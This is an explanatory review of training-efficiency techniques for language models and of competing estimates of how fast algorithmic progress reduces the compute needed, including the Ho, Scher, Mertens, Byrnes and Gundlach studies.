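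*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further than DeepSeek's earlier work, describing a model whose layers share stored entries. The model also activates only 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing. Agents gain most from these changes because their records are long.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers have usually trained language models with 16-bit numbers, in a format called BF16. Shorter numbers take up less memory and move between chips faster, and suitable chips also multiply them faster. But an 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values, and a 4-bit number only 16. These coarse numbers remain useful because each small block of them shares a scale factor, which stretches the available values to cover the block's range.

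Low precision doesn't reduce the number of operations. It is slightly less efficient when measured in FLOP, because rounding errors raise the loss a little. It saves time and money, as a better chip does, but estimates of efficiency based on FLOP don't include these savings.

Controlled tests of low-precision training have been fairly large. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit loss stayed close to the 8-bit loss throughout training, and scores on practical tasks were largely the same. Each run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 20 times as much as Tian and colleagues' dense model.

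*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares 4-bit training with 16-bit training for mixture-of-experts models. The gap in loss was under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion.

Even such a small gap matters, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates as low as 0.05 for the exponent of the scaling law. At that exponent, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to about 40% of the compute, and a 0.6% gap to about 12%. If the chips run 50% faster in the shorter format, using it is still clearly worthwhile.

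A poor training method can cancel all the compute saved by using 4-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit numbers on 160 billion tokens. At the last step, the loss was between 0.87% and 4% higher than with 16-bit numbers. The best version kept the last four blocks of the network in 16 bits. These single readings are noisy, but by the same conversion from loss to compute, a 4% gap would be equivalent to 80% of the compute.

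Short tests are also a poor guide for choosing a recipe. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter model over a trillion tokens, and the ranking of the recipes settled only late in training. A short run will expose a recipe that fails completely, but not one that slowly loses accuracy. This is a problem because developers hope to save money on the long runs.

DeepSeek began using 4-bit numbers for V4's experts only after pretraining. Current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now the main benefit is that the model takes up less memory. Nearly all of V4-Pro's parameters are in the experts, which take up roughly 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits. DeepSeek thinks future chips could make the mixed multiplication a third more efficient.

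### Muon and other optimisers

After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. AdamW, the standard choice for years, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of each parameter's adjustment separately.

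Muon updates each matrix (table) of parameters as a whole. It keeps one running average of the gradient and rescales it so that the update is about equally strong in every direction, which means bringing all the singular values close to 1. Without this rescaling, a few strong directions would dominate and the model would learn the rest slowly. DeepSeek does the rescaling with ten rounds of matrix multiplication.

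The Muon optimiser stores one running average for each parameter, while Adam stores two. This halves the optimiser's memory, saving about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). The finished model runs no faster, because the optimiser is used only during training.

Researchers disagree about how much computation the optimiser Muon saves in training. Early reports suggested that it was twice as efficient as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that such comparisons used poorly tuned baselines, so in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* they tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, with equal care. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Compared with well-tuned AdamW, the speedup from Muon and similar optimisers was at most 1.4×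 for models with 0.1 billion parameters and fell to 1.1× at 1.2 billion.

If that decline continued, Muon would be useless for frontier models. Qiu and colleagues attribute the decline to the training settings. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by fixed rules as the models grew, they found a steady gain of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the gain quickly vanished when they used the wrong rules.

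*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the sceptical study, presents a version of Muon that keeps more of the gain. It holds the overall size of each parameter matrix constant and lets training change only the matrix's direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version saved 20–30%, against about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion, it finished with a lower loss than AdamW, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. At least part of the decline seems to come from how people used Muon rather than from its principle.

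The evidence from larger models is encouraging but less precise. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) covers two mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters and about 5 × 10^22 FLOP of pretraining. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size (the amount of text processed between updates), and it kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, so a developer with a big cluster can finish training sooner.

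*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model that was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant of Muon and had no sudden jumps in loss. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4. These runs show that the optimiser works at 10^24 FLOP and above, but without matching runs that used AdamW, we can't tell how much computation it saved.

A training method that needs fewer tokens does not always take less time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests on equal amounts of data, but AdamW was ahead on the language models when compared by training time. The standard Muon code took more than half of that time. Good engineering can bring the extra work below 10%, according to earlier studies that Wen, Hall and colleagues cite, so the saving depends on how well the method is programmed as well as on the method itself.

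### Choosing and making the training text

Training on a page of spam takes as much computation as training on a page of a textbook. A typical data pipeline therefore removes duplicates, filters out bad pages with simple rules or a small model that scores quality, and sets how often training draws on each source. If the model learns more from each remaining token, it reaches the same performance with fewer tokens and therefore fewer operations.

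For V4, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages, which can degrade a model, and looked especially for scientific papers and other long documents.

The mix of sources can also change during training. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a run of 12.5 trillion tokens in which the developers started with 19 datasets, expanded the pool to 57 and adjusted the proportions at every step. They also allowed a single token to cover several words, so the 12.5 trillion tokens hold as much text as more than 15 trillion would in other recent models. This saves at least a sixth of the operations for the same text, but it also means that token counts from different developers are not strictly comparable.

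Developers often credit their data with large gains, but these claims are hard to check. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active parameters that trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens. Its predecessor trained on about 10 trillion, yet the new model scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. The developers attribute this to a better data pipeline, but they also changed the model's design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

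A controlled test trains the same model on two different datasets, as Patel and Han did at small scale.

Developers also generate training text with existing models, especially where the web offers little. For example, agents need to learn from complete, step-by-step records of software tool use, which few people publish. Moonshot built a large pipeline to produce such examples for Kimi K2 and used them in the later stages of training. Training on text written by a stronger model is a form of distillation. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens does not include the computing power used to generate and filter the text.

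### Why the savings do not multiply

The best results can't reliably be multiplied together. Combining 7× from a mixture of experts, 1.4× from Muon and perhaps 2× from shorter numbers would give almost 20×, but the first two factors count operations and the third counts time. The results also come from different experiments, each with its own baseline. Tian and colleagues used AdamW for both of their models, so their test doesn't show how large the gain would have been with Muon. Even within the design of a mixture, they varied one feature at a time and assumed that the effects were independent, which they acknowledge may miss interactions.

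Many techniques also speed up only part of the model. Suppose attention takes 35% of the operations and the feed-forward networks take 65%. If one technique halves the attention operations and another cuts the feed-forward operations to a fifth, the total falls to 17.5% + 13% = 30.5% of what it was. The combined gain is 3.3×, not the 10× you would get by multiplying the separate gains of 2× and 5×.

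Some published figures already combine several savings. DeepSeek's 2% figure for the cache includes both compression and one-byte storage, and the 27% figure for arithmetic counts each low-precision operation as less than a full one. Multiplying either figure by a further saving from low precision would count that saving twice.

New techniques can also bring new problems. While DeepSeek was training V4, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly, and the jumps always coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. One remedy was to run the router on slightly older parameters than the rest of the model. That slowed training by about 20%, so DeepSeek switched it on only for a while after each jump, which kept the overall slowdown negligible.

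Comparing complete models avoids the multiplication, but it cannot show which change caused the improvement. After pretraining alone, V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of DeepSeek's 24 benchmarks, although it has 13 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion. DeepSeek credits the architecture, data and training methods together.

SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports a similar overall figure from Moonshot, which puts the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K3 at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. K2 already used a mixture of experts and a form of Muon, so the figure covers only what Moonshot added in the year between the two models.

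## How much of past progress came from better methods?

Nobody trains frontier-sized models with old methods for comparison, so researchers estimating progress across the whole field have to rely on existing models. They estimate how much of the improvement the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to better methods. Their estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from under 3× to about 60×. Some of that spread comes from poor data, but much of it is because the researchers measured different things.

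### The baseline: 231 models from 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from a figure that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They gathered data on 231 language models whose training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. For each model they needed its publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text, and loss on one of three standard test texts.

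They began with a scaling law that treats parameters and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods make each parameter and token more effective every year, at a steady exponential rate, so a model from year Y behaves as if it had N·e^(r(Y−Y₀)) parameters and D·e^(s(Y−Y₀)) tokens, where Y₀ is a reference year. They then found the values of r, s and the constants that best match the recorded losses. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate r + s even if physical compute stays the same.

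In the researchers' preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.4×), which people usually round to 3×. The researchers tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a similar median but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

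From 2014 to 2023, actual training compute grew about a million-fold, while better methods had, by extrapolation, the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounted for about 58% of the growth in effective compute.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a tool from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. By this measure, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and methods for 5–40%. Methods' share shrank over time. It was about 41% between a 2012 recurrent network, an early design that reads text one token at a time, and an improved 2016 version. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, it was about 7%. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 7, though the interval runs from 3 to 46.

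The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×. Later experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggest that most of the estimated gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, noticed a more basic problem. The formula treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods, but some are ahead, and laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes to data gains that came from their methods, and it underestimates progress in methods. If they use less data because their methods allow them to, the formula overestimates that progress.

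Some evidence supports the second case. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a data exponent β of about 0.37, but the fit to released models gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the same correction applied to the headline figure, compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every eight months.

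Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether the laboratories with better methods used more data or less. The size of the error depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ, but a larger sample of the same kind would not remove it.

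### Benchmarks instead of loss

The 2024 study measured only loss, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Ho and a partly different team returned to the question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the capability score they had built from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They related the score C to training compute F by a straight line:

C = k·ln(F) + b

Here k is how much the score rises as compute grows while methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the efficiency gain for that year is e^(Δb/k).

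Estimating k requires families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in size. Three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Among models that set records for capability, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

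The estimate depends heavily on which of those twelve models are used. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, because Llama 3.1 has a lower k, which increases the share of improvement attributed to methods. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs. Their full range of estimates is 1× to 50× a year.

In the appendix, when they estimated k from every model with known compute, the rate fell to 2.7×. They expect that figure to be too low because bigger models also tend to be newer and better designed, so the estimate attributes to compute some gains that came from methods. When they fitted compute and release date together in one ordinary regression, using essentially the same data, the rate was 20×.

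By the same calculation, better methods alone would have raised the top score by about 0.3 points a year if training compute had stayed constant. The top score actually rose by about 0.55 points a year, so methods would account for slightly more than half of the improvement. But the estimate of 0.3 has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

### The cheapest model to reach each score

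Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, looked for the model that reached each score level with the least training compute, without using a statistical model. He took Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold (5 points, 10 points, 15 and so on), he selected the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then drew a line through them. The slope of the line shows how fast the minimum compute fell.

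The median slope was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted most was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score halves every two months.

The method tends to produce high rates for several reasons. One is that the first model to reach a score often uses far more compute than necessary, and the line then runs from it to the model that has since reached that score with the least compute. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold that week.

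The measure also includes distilled models, but leaves out the compute used to train their teacher models. Scher defends this because followers can learn from existing models, and the question is how much compute they need to catch up. Reasoning models also look efficient on this measure because part of their performance comes from extra computation at inference. Developers of newer models have also had more opportunity to tune them to the benchmarks in the index, some of which didn't exist when the older models came out.

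Errors in the compute estimates push the result in the same direction. Because the method always picks the lowest estimate, it tends to pick ones that are too low, and the lowest is likely to be even lower when there are more models to choose from. An early version of the analysis gave 200× a year because a few entries in Epoch AI's database were wrong. Scher then corrected them.

For image classifiers, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* reports that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress can vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the performance threshold. Old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, so nearly all the credit goes to the new methods.

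Scher's results vary widely. The 20-point threshold, with eight models on its line, gives 8.6× a year, while the 45-point threshold gives about 30,000×. Leaving out the 45-point threshold would lower the weighted average from 57× to about 25×. In the comments, a critic argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but expected compute requirements to fall about 13-fold over the following year, not far from Scher's forecast of 20×.

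As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of roughly 40× a year. But he chose the pair because both were unusually efficient, and the newer model writes so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to use.

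The median seems the better summary of these data, since a single odd threshold can't move it much. But 16× is a rate of catch-up, and Scher says it does not measure progress at the frontier. His overall estimate for catch-up is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The low end of that interval is slower than the 2024 baseline.

### Is there a "secret sauce"?

The estimates so far treat better methods as something the whole field shares. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the methods that everyone has from those that particular companies keep to themselves. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their regression splits each model's score y into four parts:

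ln(y/(1−y)) = constant + 0.79·log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predictions from exceeding 100%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%. The period term captures progress common to all developers, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder captures whatever is specific to a single model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute factor. The period term for the last nine months of the data is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is about 7.5, so reaching a given score in those months took about 7.5 times less compute than in the first year.

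Three findings from this paper circulate widely, and people sometimes quote them as if they were slices of one pie:

- Compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This describes the best models, and says how much of their high scores comes from their enormous training compute.
- Company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences in score. This describes the spread across the whole collection of models, most of them small.
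- Some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. This is a ratio of compute, not a share of anything. The comparison is with small developers, and it is largely a finding about smaller models.

How much of the difference in models' scores compute explains depends on which models are in the sample. If two models used the same compute, it explains none of the difference between their scores, although neither would work without it. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences, far below 80–90%. Among models from major developers alone, it explains 45%.

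A large compute advantage can also account for only a modest share of the differences in scores. Models near the top of the range used 1,321 times as much compute as models near the bottom, so even a 61-fold advantage is small next to the differences in scale. Because scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a 61-fold advantage adds only 1.4 to the log-odds. The advantage also varies widely between companies. Mertens and colleagues estimate it at 60.5× for Microsoft and 2.3× for DeepSeek. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which were trained heavily on synthetic text, so its advantage may come largely from data generated by larger models.

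Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After controlling for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, which is nearly as large as the biggest gap between companies. This variation may reflect specialisation or luck as much as skill.

Better methods have made a large difference for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of about 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold. Among top models, the log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while compute alone would have added 2.9. GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently for an OpenAI model, which cancelled out the gains from better methods.

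That frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of several months later. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the same formula attributes about 2.2 of the 2.5 points to compute. Compute would still account for most of the improvement, and the researchers also found it dominant when they excluded all models with such estimates.

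The 7.5× for shared progress looks less reliable. It amounts to about 3.5× a year, close to the 2024 baseline, but in the regression all of it came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. Among major developers alone, the shared gain is about 2.2× over the full span and is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

Mertens and colleagues differ from the Rosetta Stone result, in which methods supply about half of the progress at the frontier, largely because the two studies estimate different gains from a tenfold increase in compute when nothing else changes. Mertens and colleagues estimate this gain from models of many kinds, adjusting for developer and period. That removes part of the bias Whitfill described, but a company's newest and largest model may also use its newest methods, and the estimate then attributes their effect to compute. The Rosetta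 Stone estimate is cleaner because it uses model families with a fixed recipe, but it includes only three families. The two studies also cover different models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't count the computation those models use while answering. When they included ten of them, compute mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### Byrnes: five things under one name

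Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that "algorithmic progress" is one thing with one rate. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts the improvements into five groups:

1. Changes to the core learning method, such as the architecture and the optimiser.
2. Techniques that make long texts practical.
3. Engineering that gets more out of particular chips.
4. Better training data, including distillation.
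5. New abilities, such as working with images or reasoning at length, which have no natural measure as "efficiency".

He estimates that the first group, excluding the transformer itself and the correct settings for it, has contributed less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. Mixture of experts accounts for perhaps 3×, five smaller changes together for less than 1.5×, and everything else for perhaps 2×. The third group can't sustain exponential growth for long, because no chip can do useful work more than 100% of the time.

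Byrnes also suspects double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys many more, and the larger cluster runs at only 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5× improvement in methods, but outsiders have already assumed 60% in estimating the larger cluster's computing power. Anyone who multiplies the improvement in methods by the outsiders' estimate of growth in computing power counts the same gain twice.

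Byrnes uses this to question Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about 4× a year. That rate would compound to 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes finds impossible to reconcile with the list of known improvements. The comparison is a little unfair, since Amodei gave 4× as the current rate and cited an earlier estimate of 1.68×. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68× to 4× over those seven years, the total would be about 800×. That is still far more than 10×, and better data or engineering would have to account for the difference.

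Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It trains a model that matches GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning methods, 2.5× better engineering and 8× better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, which would have fallen 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Unlike the total cost, the split is his guess, and he says he has never trained a language model himself.

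His objection applies most strongly to treating the measured rates as a rate of invention. It matters less for predicting how much compute a given capability will need next year, because better data reduce that amount just as a better architecture does.

### Ho's second thoughts

By February 2026 Ho doubted his own baseline, and in his reassessment for Epoch AI he called Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the code behind the 2024 estimate. Fixing it hardly changed the central figure, but with updated data the 95% interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

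Yet Ho's best guess rose to 10× a year, mainly because the old figure left out the later stages of training. There are almost no public data on those stages, and the only yearly rate he could find was an informal 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Multiplying that by the 3× for pretraining would give 9×. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland settled on 6.3× a year. At that rate, better methods would account for 55% of progress if compute grows 4.5× a year.

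Ho finds his figure of 10× a year hard to believe when he applies it to GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out almost six years apart, so DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, but their designs are not that different. He thinks better data and the growing benefit of some methods at larger scales explain much of the gap, but he isn't sure they explain all of it. He gets a lower rate, 2× to 5× a year, from comparisons such as that of GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, an older and easier version of the exam that Mertens and colleagues used.

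He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and trusts only the broad conclusion that efficiency improves several-fold a year. That seems about right, since studies with quite different weaknesses mostly produce estimates of 3× or more. But it remains very uncertain how much of past progress came from better methods and how much from more computing power.

Policy documents show the same spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, uses the 2024 baseline of roughly 2–6× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×. At 3× a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 a little over two years from now. At 60×, the same drop would take about seven months. A law that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute would need revising far sooner at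 the faster rate.

| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.4×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute to reach a given capability score, without distilled models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Scher | Fall in the least compute that reaches a given score, with distilled models | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) |
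| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, without reasoning models | About 3.5× |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods alone since 2018, beyond the transformer | About 1.3× |
| Ho's reassessment | Best guess for all stages of training, including data | 10× (2–50×) |

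## Do better methods need large computers to pay off?

Most estimates of yearly progress assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small model as on a large one. That is true of some methods, but others save almost nothing in a small experiment and a great deal in a frontier run. If many of the important methods are like that, part of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas saving a larger share of compute as training runs grow.

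### A constant gain and a growing gain

In the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is loss and C is training compute, a method that makes training three times as efficient at every scale leaves the exponent α unchanged. It saves two-thirds of the compute at both 10^18 and 10^26 FLOP. If a method raises α, its efficiency gain grows with training compute.

Suppose an old method has α = 0.05, a new one has α = 0.06, and they reach the same loss at 10^18 FLOP. To match a larger run of C FLOP with the new method, the old method needs some greater amount, C′. If E is the same for both, their losses are equal when

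(C′/10^18)^0.05 = (C/10^18)^0.06

Raising both sides to the power 20 gives C′/10^18 = (C/10^18)^1.2, and the efficiency gain is therefore

C′/C = (C/10^18)^0.2

| Training compute (FLOP) | A constant 3× gain | Gain from raising α from 0.05 to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3× | 0.4× |
| 10^18 | 3× | 1× |
| 10^20 | 3× | 2.5× |
| 10^23 | 3× | 10× |
| 10^26 | 3× | 40× |

A researcher who tried the new method at 10^16 FLOP would find that it needed two and a half times as much compute as the old one, and would probably drop it.

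Measured progress can also continue without new ideas. If the largest runs grow 4.3× a year, the new method's gain over the old one grows by 4.3^0.2, or about 1.34×, every year. Comparing each year's best model with the old method would show a 34% yearly improvement in methods, although developers had used the same new method throughout. The measured improvement would end as soon as the runs stopped growing.

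### Two old changes that account for most of the gain

The main evidence that real methods behave like this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, released the paper in November 2025 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. They trained small models with old and new components to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated between 2012 and 2023.

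They began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a model at a time. They replaced modern parts of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, to an earlier point in each layer. Using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent gave 1.67×, a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×.

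Multiplying such gains exaggerates the total. Four changes whose gains multiply to 3.55× gave only 1.33× together, or 2.7× when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap makes the modern engine look more important than it was.

All the changes tested, including the switch to transformers, together improved efficiency by 7.9×. Published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers contribute less than another factor of 10. This brings the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

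They looked for the missing factor in the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a standard recurrent network before the transformer arrived in 2017. It stores what it remembers in a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token. Beren Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, adds that the training signal in recurrent networks fades as it travels back through the text token by token. That limits how long a passage the network can learn from, however large the network is.

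Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a scaling law to the best runs. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, which means that loss fell faster with added compute for transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the removable part of the loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

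A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements seem to give a nearly constant gain as compute grows. If the 0.004 difference in exponent is real and persists, it increases the gain by a further factor of about 1.7 when compute grows 100,000-fold.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. At 10^18 FLOP, the two rules give similar models, with roughly 50 and 80 million parameters. At 10^26 FLOP, by the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, the old rule gives 34 trillion parameters trained on 480 billion tokens, and the new one gives 330 billion parameters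 trained on 50 trillion tokens.

The same formulas give a gain from switching rules of about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and over 100× at 10^26. The last figure is relative to a mistake that no leading lab still makes, but it shows how a single correction can keep producing "progress" for years.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers gives a 352× gain, the new balance between parameters and text gives 3.7×, and everything else gives 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000× gain they set out to explain is 6.5 times as large as this total, and they suggest that data, tokenisers or many small innovations might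 fill the gap.

The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest transformer trained for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 scale. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. The paper's conference abstract gives 6,930×, about twice the figure in the revised version.

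The LSTM's exponent is the least reliable input. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. In these experiments, the LSTM's training signal also reached back only 32 tokens, a setting taken from earlier work, while the transformer trained on sequences of 128.

The total and its gap from 22,000× therefore deserve little weight. The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported, because that advantage grew from 7.9× to 29× within the range the team tested. The two scale-dependent changes also still accounted for most of the gain in the team's sensitivity tests.

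If that is right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary dense transformers. Steven Byrnes uses a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that much of Ho and colleagues' rate is an artefact of their method.

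Small developers have also gained much less than the headline figure. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32× hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

### Other gains that change with scale

The gain from mixture of experts probably grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant 2×, but the scaling law that Tian and colleagues fitted predicts more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP. The research organisation Forethought mentions another estimate, of 20× at 10^20 FLOP, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). These two estimates differ widely, but both rise with scale. If the gain does grow, the scale-dependent share of past progress is larger than Gundlach and colleagues found.

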